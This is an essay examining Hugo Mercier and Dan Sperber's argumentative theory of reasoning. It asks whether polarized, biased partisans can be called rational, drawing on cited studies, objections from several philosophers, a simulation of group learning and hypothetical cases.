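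Mercier and Sperber didn't think such cases were typical. They warned that studies like this may give too gloomy a picture, since demonstrations of error are "much more publishable" than reports of success. They thought reasoning usually leads to good decisions, because good decisions are usually easier to justify. But the result also depends on which reasons a person has learned. People often keep paying for a failing project because giving up seems wasteful, but economics students who have learned that this is a fallacy have a reason to stop. Presumably the same applies in politics, and a voter whose friends all support one party will know plenty of reasons for its policies, whether the policies are good or bad.

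In 2012, Mercier objected that Santibáñez Yáñez had drawn a "rather bleak picture" of what people gain from reasoning and argument. By 2016, he was also questioning the standards psychologists used to judge people's reasoning. He favoured moving from classical logic towards Bayesian norms, which he thought better captured the strength of everyday arguments. In one of his examples, someone concludes from lion tracks that there is a lion, because if there were a lion, there would be tracks. Classical logic rejects this argument because something else could have made the tracks. But suppose you think there is a 1% chance of a lion nearby, and fresh tracks are 500 times as likely if there is one as if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing the tracks should make you about 83% confident that there is a lion.

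The new standard didn't change Mercier's view of solitary reasoning. When his 2017 book with Sperber came out, he told the political scientist Henry Farrell, in *Most of what you think you know about human reasoning is wrong*, that if people start with a wrong idea, reasoning "rarely does them any good".

His more recent interviews are more cheerful. In Circulating Ideas' *Hugo Mercier*, an interview for librarians, he said that "on the whole, I think we are kind of rational". In 2024 he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that people are "mostly rational" with their colleagues, friends and family, and change their minds when they should. He thinks psychologists are too fond of demonstrating that people are silly. He compares this to ignoring the marvel of human speech and being amazed that speakers occasionally can't remember a word.

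Most of these statements are compatible, because reasoning is only a small part of thinking. In 2023, Mercier said on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, Mindscape, that most animals behave rationally without reasoning, whereas people sometimes use reasoning to delude themselves. So he can say both that people are mostly sensible and that they reason badly when alone.

But he seems to have changed what he means by "rational". He and Carroll discussed a doomsday cult whose prediction failed. By Mercier's account, about half the members gave up on the cult and the rest became more committed. He thinks staying may have made sense for people whose only friends were in the cult, and he warned against confusing "irrational" with "false". This is a point about practical rationality, but the "crazy beliefs" of 2011 were failures of epistemic rationality. A member who stays for her friends may be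 choosing well and still believe something her evidence plainly contradicts.

He also seems to have changed his mind about backfire. In 2016 he wrote that a weak argument against a strong opinion might strengthen that opinion. In 2024 he said that people who hear something implausible will at worst ignore it. Someone who believes that the Nile is 5,000 miles long and hears that it is 3,000 won't decide that it is 6,000. He now counts at least two documented cases of backfire, compared with dozens or even hundreds of experiments in which people moved towards a good argument. His later view fits the evidence better.

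### Stubborn rather than gullible

In his 2020 book, *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. He describes how they check what others tell them, an ability known as epistemic vigilance. He renamed it "open vigilance" to emphasise that being able to check messages lets people accept far more of them.

The most basic check is whether a claim fits what listeners already believe, though a good argument or trust in the speaker can overcome their doubts. How much they trust someone depends on the topic and the situation. You will probably believe a friend's news about someone she saw yesterday, and you may ask her for help with your computer if she has fixed one before. But if she advises you to fold while you are playing poker against her, you won't trust the advice, however honest she usually is, because she gains if you lose.

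Mercier thinks that people are generally good at judging when to trust others, and that most of their mistakes come from trusting too little. In experiments, people estimate a quantity such as the length of the Nile and then see the estimate of someone who is just as well informed. Because both estimates are equally likely to be right, people should move halfway towards the other one, but on average they move only a third of the way. When people can discuss their estimates, the person who knows more has more influence.

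Mass persuasion is difficult for the same reason. According to the historian Ian Kershaw, Nazi propaganda succeeded only with people who already believed what it claimed. It failed to turn factory workers against communism or to win support for killing disabled people. Later studies found that antisemitic propaganda had a small effect in areas that were already very antisemitic, and no effect or the opposite effect elsewhere. In Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation*, Mercier cites a recent study in which companies that doubled their television advertising budgets sold only about 1% more.

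Many false beliefs therefore begin with the believer rather than with a clever liar. Mercier points out that some people have opposed vaccines everywhere since vaccination began, but their reasons keep changing. Some people once feared that the smallpox vaccine would turn them into cows, and others now fear autism or sterility. He thinks the unease comes first, because injecting a healthy baby with something related to a disease seems like a bad idea, and that people then take whatever justification is available. This applies the view of reasoning from his work with Sperber to whole societies.

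### How trust can drive sensible people apart

Mercier's favourite example of people giving up beliefs they care about comes from mathematics. Bertrand Russell and David Hilbert spent years trying to build simple logical foundations for the subject. Mercier says they gave up as soon as they read Kurt Gödel's proof that it was impossible. This account is probably oversimplified, and a proof is an unusually favourable example because readers can check it without trusting its author. Mercier also says that arguments about health or politics usually depend on trust. If he tells you that a vaccine is safe because medical authorities have found no major side effects, you will understand the argument, but it won't persuade you unless you and he have "the same background of trust".

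Suppose two sisters, Clare and Judith, are each 50% confident that a new bail law has increased crime. One newspaper, the *Courier*, reports that it has, and another, the *Post*, reports that it hasn't. The *Courier* once covered a strike at Clare's factory accurately, so she thinks it is right about such things 80% of the time and the *Post* only 55% of the time. Judith had a similar experience with the *Post*, so her estimates are the reverse. By Bayes' rule, Clare should now be about 77% confident that the law has increased crime, and Judith only 23%.

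Their trust in the newspapers will then diverge too. Clare thinks the *Post* was probably wrong about the bail law, so she has a reason to trust it less next time, and Judith has the same reason to distrust the *Courier*. Neither has misused her evidence. But their beliefs are only as good as their estimates of how reliable the two newspapers are, and one accurate story about a strike is weak evidence of reliability.

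Another mistake could make this much worse. Mercier thinks people often fail to notice when several others got their information from the same source. Suppose Clare hears the *Courier*'s claim from three friends, trusts each as much as the newspaper, and doesn't realise they all read it there. She will count one report as three and become about 98% confident. As Mercier says, her friends' agreement is still some evidence, because it shows they found the newspaper believable, but it is much weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be.

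Mercier thinks party supporters can be fairly objective about whether a story is true, but they avoid sharing stories that would make them look disloyal. So if Clare's friends notice an error in the *Courier*, they may not mention it.

Distrust of the other side can grow in a similar way. Mercier argues that people do see their opponents on social media, but they see the most extreme ones, because outrageous posts get the most attention. If the only Republicans a Democrat sees are offensive, she will probably conclude that Republicans mean harm. She will then have less reason to believe what any Republican tells her. This dislike between the parties could eventually lead to disagreement about facts, even though Mercier thinks Americans' opinions are closer together than most of them believe.

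### Beliefs that cost little

Mercier distinguishes between *intuitive* and *reflective* beliefs. If his wife tells him she will be home tonight, he will plan his evening around it, just as he would if he had seen her there. This is an intuitive belief. A reflective belief can be just as confident but has little effect on what a person does. Mercier is sure that the Earth is spinning at great speed, but he doesn't feel carsick. (In 2011, he and Sperber used "reflective" for beliefs that people hold because of reasons they are aware of.)

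His main example is conspiracy theories. An employee who sees her boss shredding incriminating documents will probably be frightened and keep quiet. But people happily claim in public that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001, although an agency capable of that could easily silence them. In Pakistan, where people have good reason to fear the intelligence services, nobody holds conferences to denounce their plots.

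People can even benefit from such beliefs. They may make friends among fellow believers or enjoy feeling that they know something others don't. Saying something that outsiders find outrageous can also prove a person's loyalty, because she will find it hard to join any other group afterwards. Mercier admits that this last idea is speculative. He has also suggested that some conspiracy theorists want to work things out for themselves instead of accepting what they read in newspapers. However, in a 2026 paper, Baudouin, Altay and Mercier reported only a weak link between belief in conspiracies and a preference for first-hand evidence.

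Many partisan beliefs also have little practical effect on the people who hold them, because a single vote is so unlikely to decide an election. The economist Bryan Caplan has used this to explain why voters who choose their cars carefully hold foolish opinions about policy. Mercier broadly agrees, but adds that public opinion about the economy has usually followed real conditions closely, and that people can vote sensibly on the few issues they care about most.

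If partisans are partly just cheering for their side, they should answer differently when they are paid for correct answers. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. They asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, and offered some of them small payments for correct answers. The payments reduced the gap between the parties by more than half. The gap shrank further when the researchers also paid people for admitting they didn't know.

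This is good evidence that surveys exaggerate how much partisans disagree about facts. Money doesn't seem to make people reason better. Mercier and Sperber note that paying people to solve Wason's card task makes them think more but leaves them just as biased. So many partisans probably already suspected that their side's answer was wrong, or knew they were guessing, though some may instead have given whatever answer they thought the researchers wanted. Part of the gap remained, so the parties do seem to disagree about some facts.

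Beliefs that do little harm to the people who hold them can still harm others. Mercier thinks that public fear of nuclear power helped close plants in countries such as Germany, and that thousands of people died because coal plants replaced them. He doesn't call the fearful voters irrational, but he says their mistake is close to immoral because other people suffer the consequences.

### Costly mistakes

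Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier for 80,000 Hours, suggested that excusing people's silliest beliefs because they don't act on them might be a bait-and-switch. Mercier partly agreed, but replied that people sensibly take less care over beliefs that don't matter to them. Wiblin then asked about false beliefs that do hurt the believer. Many amateurs trade shares from home and lose their savings, although a little research would show them that nearly everyone who tries it loses money. Others join sales schemes in which only the earliest recruits can profit.

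Mercier answered that day traders are really gambling, and that nobody has to persuade them to do it. They hear about the few people who made millions but not about someone who lost $10,000, because that story is dull. As for the sales schemes, he suggested that many people enjoy selling things to their friends, but admitted that he didn't know how much most of them lose. His country's enthusiasm for homeopathy also puzzles him. He asked readers of his book to explain it, and four years later he had not received a good answer.

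These replies may show that people aren't gullible, but they don't show that people are rational. A man who loses his pension because he trusted his own hunches about the stock market has made a terrible mistake, even if nobody deceived him. The replies are also a little too convenient, because Mercier can call a false belief reflective if it does the believer no harm, and if it does a lot of harm, he can say that the believer came up with it himself or enjoys acting on it. To test his account, researchers need to decide in advance which beliefs are harmless to the believer and then see whether people abandon them when they have more to lose by being wrong, as Bullock and colleagues did.

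In *The Marketplace of Rationalizations* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Williams argues that people often want to believe something for reasons other than its truth, but can only believe it if they find a justification. When many people want the same belief, commentators and media outlets compete to supply justifications, earning money and status. Williams agrees with Mercier that the audience is looking for these arguments rather than being fooled by them, but the arguments could still do a lot of harm.

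Mercier tends to conclude that online misinformation changes few minds, because committed partisans consume 80% to 90% of it and had already made up their minds. Yet in 2016 he noted that people who reason alone sometimes fail to find good enough reasons for a belief and give it up. Someone with a constant supply of justifications is much less likely to do so. Mercier also accepts that propaganda can do terrible harm without changing anyone's opinion. Antisemites learned from Nazi propaganda that their neighbours agreed with them and that the government wouldn't punish them for attacking Jews.

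### Is caution towards outsiders well aimed?

Mercier thinks people are cautious partly because misplaced trust hurts straight away. If you lend your drill to a neighbour and he keeps it, you lose the drill and soon know you misjudged him. If you refuse, you may lose years of mutual favours, but that loss is harder to imagine, and you may never learn that he would have returned the drill. Experience should therefore correct too much trust more reliably than too much distrust.

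Something similar seems to happen between parties. Participants in the study by Braghieri and colleagues preferred to talk to their own side, so they had little chance to find out how much the other side could have taught them.

Mercier partly defends this caution. Our ancestors knew almost everyone they talked to and could question them at length, but modern readers often can't tell who is behind a claim or argue with its author. He thinks it is reasonable in those conditions to mostly ignore messages that conflict with what you believe. But partisans don't distrust all strangers equally. Clare has never met the journalists at either newspaper, yet she believes the *Courier* and doubts the *Post*. Her caution would protect her better if she checked the *Courier* as carefully as the *Post*, especially when it tells her what she already thinks.

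Even honest caution can rely on poor clues. Mercier's example is Wikipedia, which many people distrust because anyone can edit it, although it is very reliable. He once made the opposite mistake when he gave 20 euros for a taxi to a well-dressed stranger who claimed to be a doctor and never paid him back.

Mercier's defence of ordinary people doesn't mean he thinks they are well informed. He says that "we don't accept enough new information", and that people should worry less about being fooled and more about what they are missing from those they distrust. He expects better institutions to help more than better habits. Conspiracy theories are less popular in countries whose governments are honest, and he thinks the best way for governments and the media to win trust is to be trustworthy. If a government often lies to its citizens, they are right to be suspicious of it, even when it tells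 them the truth about vaccines.

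## Does a bias that serves a purpose count as rational?

Mercier defends ordinary people mostly by pointing out that many of their mistakes cost them little and that they are usually sensible about whom to trust. The theory he developed with Sperber suggests another defence, which could clear polarized people even when their beliefs are badly wrong:

1. Reasoning evolved mainly so that people could argue with each other.
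2. We should judge a device by how well it performs its function in its normal conditions.
3. People polarize when they reason outside those conditions, either alone or among allies.
4. Therefore, polarized people are not reasoning defectively.

Mercier and Landemore come close to this conclusion. They write that even when reasoning leads to polarization and overconfidence, it is "still doing well what it is designed to do". But their claim is about reasoning, a mental ability, and the conclusion above is about people. An ability can work properly even when the person using it does badly.

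### Pens and hands

Mercier and Landemore ask us to think about reasoning as we would a manufactured object, such as a pen. A pen works best in a fairly careful hand, on paper, with the tip down, above ground and at ordinary air pressure, because engineers designed it for those conditions. It may not write at all when held upside down, but that doesn't make it a bad pen.

Natural selection plays the role in living things that engineers play in machines. To identify a biological device's normal conditions, in Millikan's sense, we therefore need to know what it evolved to do and in what environment. According to Mercier and Landemore, the normal conditions for reasoning are an actual or potential discussion between people who disagree.

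Mercier and Landemore compare the usual tests of reasoning to testing people's hands by asking people to walk on them. Most people would fall over, and the rest would move slowly and with great effort. A researcher who thought hands were for walking would conclude that they work very badly. Mercier and Landemore think psychologists make the same mistake when they judge reasoning by how much it improves a person's private beliefs.

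The comparison with walking on one's hands shows that poor results don't have to come from a poor device. But people who can't walk on their hands can use their feet, while someone who has to decide alone whether a study of handgun bans is any good has no other ability made for the job. Her intuitions about statistics probably won't help much. She has to use reasoning whether or not it evolved for this, so its weaknesses matter to her.

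It's also doubtful that a lone person's reasoning is "doing well" what it evolved to do. Mercier and Landemore say that its function is to find *and* evaluate arguments, and a person thinking alone does only the first. They also say in the same article that a mechanism risks "dysfunctioning" when people use it for tasks other than the one it evolved for, a description that seems more accurate here.

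They avoid drawing moral conclusions from this. In a footnote, they warn that it would be a fallacy to infer that people *ought* to reason mostly in the conditions for which reasoning evolved. They recommend public discussion for the practical reason that people reason better there. They also don't claim that we should leave the myside bias alone because it is a normal feature of reasoning, and by the same logic, that doesn't excuse the bias either. We can use the function of reasoning to judge whether someone's ability to reason is broken, but we need another standard to judge whether she has used it well.

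### Did the bias evolve for argument?

The defence also depends on a disputed account of how reasoning evolved. Mercier and Sperber rely heavily on the myside bias as evidence that reasoning evolved for argument. Michel and Peters (2020), in *Confirmation bias without rhyme or reason*, point out that if this theory is right, the bias should appear only in reasoning. They argue that it also appears elsewhere, which would undermine the main evidence for the theory. Mercier and Sperber could reply that the other cases are different tendencies that only look similar. But the more such tendencies there are, the less reason we have to think that the myside bias needs a special explanation.

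*The Evolution of Reason Giving and Confirmation Bias* rejects three attempts to explain the bias as something that helps people reason together. The philosopher Uwe Peters (2020), in *What Is the Function of Confirmation Bias?*, also rejects three recent explanations and offers his own. He suggests that the bias evolved because it helps people change others, and society, to match what they already believe. For example, a teacher decides that a shy pupil is clever. She notices his good answers, overlooks his bad ones and gives him harder work, and by the end of the year he really is one of the best in the class.

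If Peters is right, the bias works properly only when a belief can help to make itself true. Believing that a handgun ban saves lives doesn't make it do so. But a partisan who believes that the other party's supporters dislike her may treat them so coldly that they come to dislike her. Her belief would then be accurate, and the bias would have served its purpose by making polarization worse.

We therefore can't be sure what the bias is for. But even if Mercier and Sperber are right about its purpose, the defence has other problems.

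### Persuading well and believing well

A person can be very good at persuading others of things she has no good reason to believe. Labinaz thinks Mercier and Sperber treat two different abilities as one: seeing whether a conclusion follows from some premises, and changing people's minds. People can persuade others without seeing whether their conclusions follow, as politicians often do in television debates, and they can work out what follows from some premises without wanting to convince anyone.

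In Labinaz's view, Mercier and Sperber value reasoning only as a tool for getting what we want from other people. He thinks that on their account, our ancestors would have had no use for reasoning if they had found an easier way to change minds. He prefers an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, who saw rationality as a concern that what we say and do is justified, together with some ability to act on that concern. By this standard, a speaker who wins people over with an argument she never checked has not been rational.

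This is a little unfair to Mercier and Sperber, who think listeners want the truth. With demanding listeners, persuading well and reasoning well usually go together. They stop going together when the listeners already agree with you or when there are no listeners, which is when the theory expects people to polarize. So the defence is weakest for polarized people, the group it is meant to defend.

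Godden (2015), in *Argumentation, Rationality, and Psychology of Reasoning*, describes a standard that he thinks most theories of argument share. Rational people base their views on reasons and hold them only as firmly as those reasons justify. They also have a duty to other people to give their reasons when asked, and to change their view when offered better reasons for a different one.

To hold a view rationally, you must hold it because of good reasons, not just have them. Suppose someone gives three reasons for her opinion and accepts your refutation of each, but doesn't change her mind. Godden thinks we would start to suspect that these were never her real reasons, and eventually that she had none. This is a serious problem for many partisans if Mercier and Sperber are right that people mostly think of reasons after they have reached their conclusions. Nora, the canvasser who found a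 flaw in the study she disliked, could test herself by asking how certain she would be about the handgun ban if the flaw turned out not to matter. If she would be just as certain, her certainty never depended on the flaw.

Godden accepts that it is pointless to demand more of people than a human brain can do. But he warns against going from "ought implies can" to "does implies ought", which would make what people normally do the standard for what they should do. The defence of polarized people, which treats a habit as faultless because everyone has it, is open to this objection. People can do better, as they did when researchers asked them for reasons against their own answers. Mercier and Landemore agree that people can get around the bias by making an effort to consider another opinion, although they think getting rid of it is very difficult.

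Godden also proposes that we think of reasoning as a social activity in which people justify their claims to each other. This sounds a lot like Mercier and Sperber's view, but he combines it with a demanding standard for good reasoning. So we can agree with Mercier and Sperber about what reasoning is for without being more lenient towards people who reason badly.

### Can evolution excuse us?

Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014), in *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, object to arguments of this kind. They call the mistake a *locus shift*. Someone shows that a way of thinking made evolutionary sense, then credits the person who thinks that way with being rational.

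Superstition may be a bias that serves a purpose. An animal that misses a real danger may die, while one that flees from a harmless noise loses only a little energy. Natural selection may therefore have favoured minds that see too many causes and threats. This could explain why some people fear black cats, but it doesn't make them rational, just as a good immune system doesn't make someone clever. A trait can also help an animal's genes without helping the animal. A bee that dies when it stings an intruder helps copies of its genes survive in its sisters but gains nothing for itself.

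Boudry and colleagues contrast superstition with wearing a seat belt. A driver who wears one knows that a crash is unlikely but would be terrible, and that buckling up takes almost no effort. The superstitious person is also being careful, but only the driver has worked out a good reason for it.

Boudry and colleagues also discuss gamblers who think that black is "due" after a long run of red. The psychologist Steven Pinker has defended this habit because few things in nature behave like roulette wheels. After five days of rain, for example, a sunny day may be more likely. He concludes that in a world without casinos, the gambler's fallacy would rarely be a fallacy. Boudry and colleagues answer that we live in a world with casinos. An experienced gambler has everything he needs to realise that previous spins don't affect the next one, and many gamblers do resist the fallacy.

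The same answer applies to polarization. Our ancestors may have been safe relying on other people to point out the flaws in their arguments. But someone who knows that everybody in the room agrees with her knows that nobody is likely to point out the flaws in hers, and she can allow for that.

Some defences that appeal to the environment succeed. In experiments, doctors sometimes ignore how rare a disease is when they interpret a test result. But real patients come to the doctor because they have symptoms, so the disease is more common among them than in the general population. Boudry and colleagues accept this defence because it gives the doctors a good reason of their own, without any appeal to evolution. The arguments that polarized people may be updating their beliefs rationally are defences of this kind, so whether they succeed doesn't depend on what reasoning evolved for.

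Boudry and colleagues also think that people who act automatically are neither rational nor irrational. To catch a ball, a fielder runs so that the ball stays at a constant angle in his view, usually without knowing it, and it would be odd to call this rational. Mercier and Sperber think people find reasons largely by intuition, so perhaps polarized people are neither rational nor irrational either. This is plausible for the arguments that first come to someone's mind, but less plausible for what she does next, since she can decide whether to look for arguments on the other side and whether to act on the ones she has.

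### Defective, misused or unlucky

We can't fault a screwdriver for working poorly as a crowbar, but Boudry and colleagues add that we may still be able to fault the person who used it as one. Similarly, when someone reasons badly outside the normal conditions for reasoning, we have to ask whether her ability to reason is defective, whether she is misusing it, or whether she has just been unlucky.

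A person's ability to reason would be defective if, say, a brain injury had left her unable to see why a broken subway line is a reason not to take it. Hardly any partisans are like this. They come up with arguments easily and can judge other people's arguments well, at least on simple questions.

The choice between misuse and bad luck is harder. Mercier and Landemore compare reasoning outside its normal conditions to looking at an object under water, which seems to be somewhere it isn't. The first time you try to spear a fish, you aim where it seems to be and miss, because it is deeper than it looks. Your eyes work fine, and you had no way of knowing. But if you miss the same way a hundred times and still don't aim lower, you can no longer excuse the misses by where the fish seemed to be.

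Similarly, someone who grows up under a government that censors every opposing view is mostly unlucky. So is someone who joins a discussion without realising that the organisers invited only people who share her opinion. The members of Nora's party branch have less of an excuse, because they know they all support stricter gun laws and could easily do something about it. Mercier and Landemore suggest that a group vote before it discusses an issue, and skip the discussion if everyone agrees. It could instead ask one member to argue for the other side.

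Most partisans probably fall in between. They know they mainly hear from their own side, but not how much this has affected them, and finding an opponent who will discuss things properly takes time and some courage. I would call this misuse, though usually a mild and understandable kind.

### Two engineers and a bridge

Another defence starts from the group instead of the individual. In a passage that Dogramaci quotes, Mercier and Sperber imagine two engineers choosing a bridge design. Ella prefers a suspension bridge and Dick a cantilever bridge. They could both research all the advantages and disadvantages of both designs. Or each could look only for points in favour of their own design and against the other, and then they could debate. If there are 20 points to discover, each has to find only ten. As long as judging an argument is easier than thinking of one, they will reach an equally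 good decision with less work.

Dogramaci doubts that the bias evolved to divide the work of finding reasons. Engineers need to consider an unusual number of obscure points, but the reasons for and against most everyday choices aren't hard to find. When we miss them, he says, the myside bias is usually the cause. He thinks dividing the work makes more sense for long mathematical proofs. If you spend your life trying to prove a conjecture and I spend mine trying to refute it, we may discover useful steps that neither of us would have found by giving each side half our attention.

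This criticism seems right about choosing where to have lunch, but less so about politics, where the effects of a law can be at least as hard to foresee as the problems with a bridge. The bigger difficulty is that Ella and Dick benefit from searching one-sidedly, which doesn't require them to believe one-sidedly. Ella could spend a week collecting points in favour of the suspension bridge while staying only 55% confident that it is better, because she knows that Dick is collecting points on the other side. The division of labour gives her no reason to become certain before she has heard from him. Polarized people do become certain, often without hearing the other side's case.

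### A model of biased learners

Researchers can test whether stubborn people help a group by simulating the group on a computer. In *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) simulate a group of learners who have to find out which of two slot machines pays out more often. Machine A pays out 49.9% of the time and machine B 50%. Gabriel and O'Connor made the difference tiny because the problem would otherwise be too easy.

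Each learner begins with a weak, randomly chosen opinion of each machine. In every round, she plays the machine she thinks is better 1,000 times and tells everyone else how often it paid out. She always learns from her own results, but simulated confirmation bias makes her more likely to ignore other people's results the less she expected them. If she thinks a result had probability *p*, she accepts it with probability *p* raised to the power *t*, where *t* is the strength of her bias. When *t* is zero, she accepts everything.

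The table shows what Gabriel and O'Connor's formula gives for a learner who is already almost certain that a machine pays out half the time.

| Strength of bias (*t*) | Chance of accepting a report of 500 wins in 1,000 | Chance of accepting a report of 460 wins in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 0.6% |

Gabriel and O'Connor simulated 1,000 groups for each combination of settings. The stronger the bias, the more often groups ended up agreeing on the better machine, but the longer they took to agree. Every group without bias agreed within 10,000 rounds, while a few groups with the strongest bias still hadn't agreed after 30,000.

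Stubbornness helps because these groups can give up on the better option too soon. Suppose machine B is better but has a run of bad luck, and everyone switches to A. Nobody plays B after that, so nobody can discover the mistake. Overrating A is less dangerous, because people who keep playing A will find out how often it pays. If some learners are slow to give up on B, the group has more time to see that its poor results were only bad luck.

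Too much stubbornness is harmful. In another version of the model, learners always rejected unlikely results instead of occasionally accepting them. Some learners who preferred A then ignored all the evidence for B, and the group could stay divided forever.

These results support the idea that bias can help a group, but they don't fit Mercier and Sperber's theory very well. The learners exchange results rather than arguments. More importantly, they are biased when they *evaluate* what others tell them, which Mercier and Sperber say people mostly do fairly. The learners also report every result, whether or not it suits them. If each camp published only the results it liked, as real partisans often do, there would be no reason to expect the same benefits.

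It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from bias itself. The table shows that these learners ignore many results that fit their beliefs perfectly, so they are partly slow to learn. Gabriel and O'Connor note that in similar models, groups also do better when their members communicate less or mistrust each other a little, since anything that preserves different opinions for longer can help. Unbiased people could get the same advantage by agreeing that some of them will keep playing the machine that looks worse. Gabriel and O'Connor leave open whether their result applies to real groups.

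### When the group succeeds

Even if biased people make a group wiser, it doesn't follow that any of them is rational. If you guess that an ox weighs 100 kilos more than it does, and I guess that it weighs 100 kilos less, the average of our guesses is exactly right, but we are both wrong. In a paper about science, Uwe Peters similarly argues that values which push researchers towards a conclusion they have already chosen can make science as a whole more reliable, even when they harm the individual researcher's thinking.

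Crediting the members with what the group achieves is another locus shift, this time from the group to the person. It would be fair only if the members knew they were playing a part in the group's work. A scientist may rationally work on a theory she considers unlikely because everyone else is working on the popular one and somebody ought to check, but she hasn't convinced herself that the unlikely theory is true. Few partisans see themselves this way. And if two camps never exchange arguments, the group hasn't succeeded either, so there is no success to credit to its members.

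### When the group suffers

A bias can also be good for each member of a group but bad for everyone together, which is the danger the psychologist Keith Stanovich sees in the myside bias. ETHOS, published by Singapore's Civil Service College, reviewed his book *The Bias That Divides Us* (2021) in *Book Review* (2023). According to the review, people often care more about whether a belief is useful than whether it is true, especially when it is key to their membership of a group. Someone whose friends are all in the "wellness" community may go on recommending homeopathy whatever the evidence shows, because he would rather keep his friends than be right.

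Loyalty can affect what people think they have seen. After a rough American football game between Dartmouth and Princeton, researchers showed students from both colleges the same film of it. Among Princeton students, 86% said Dartmouth had started the rough play, compared with 36% of Dartmouth students.

Suppose a town has 1,000 partisans, and each gains 10 points' worth of friendship and status by sharing every belief of her own camp. Her one-sidedness also makes the town's decisions slightly worse, so each of the 1,000, including her, loses 0.02 points. She comes out almost 10 points ahead. But if all 1,000 do the same, each gains 10 points and loses 20. They would all be better off if everyone stopped, but anyone who stopped alone would lose 10 points and save only 0.02.

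This is a better defence of individual partisans than the one based on evolution, because it refers to their own interests. But, as with the cult member who stays for her friends, it defends their choices, not their beliefs. It also gives the rest of us a reason to change the situation. Stanovich's suggestions include being wary of the tribal side of our own parties and being comfortable with opinions our allies don't share. According to the review, people who belong to several communities have divided loyalties, so they should also find it easier to disagree with any one of them.

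### Four evenings in a kitchen

Leo lives in a town where the council wants to turn an empty hotel into housing for refugees. He is mildly against the plan because the town has only one doctor. He spends four evenings thinking about it, without reading anything or talking to anyone. He realizes that the school is full, that there are hardly any buses, and that the hotel will never reopen and bring back its jobs. By the fourth evening, he is certain that the plan will ruin the town.

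If the function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments, Leo has done the first part well. He has several points ready in case anyone disagrees with him. But he hasn't evaluated them, and nobody else was in the kitchen to do it for him. His reasoning is incomplete, even though his ability to reason isn't broken.

His evidence doesn't justify his certainty. He was right to change his mind a little, since he hadn't thought about the school before. But he spent four evenings looking for reasons against the plan, and he would have found some even if it had been an excellent plan. He can't blame the one-sidedness of his reasons on bad luck, because he knew which side he was thinking about. If he had spent one of those evenings on the other side, he might have realised that the new residents would bring customers to the local shops.

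Whether he has served his goals depends on what they are. He has prepared quite well if he wants to speak against the plan at a public meeting on Saturday, but he may make an expensive mistake if he is deciding whether to sell his house before the refugees arrive.

Whether Leo's bias helps the town depends on whether he goes to Saturday's meeting. Suppose he goes and learns that the council will pay for a second doctor. He drops his objection about the doctors, but nobody can answer his point about the buses, so the council agrees to add a route. His evenings of one-sided reasoning have improved the plan. If he stays at home, the buses never come up, and he goes on believing that there will be only one doctor. But even if the meeting goes well, he was wrong to be so certain on Friday.
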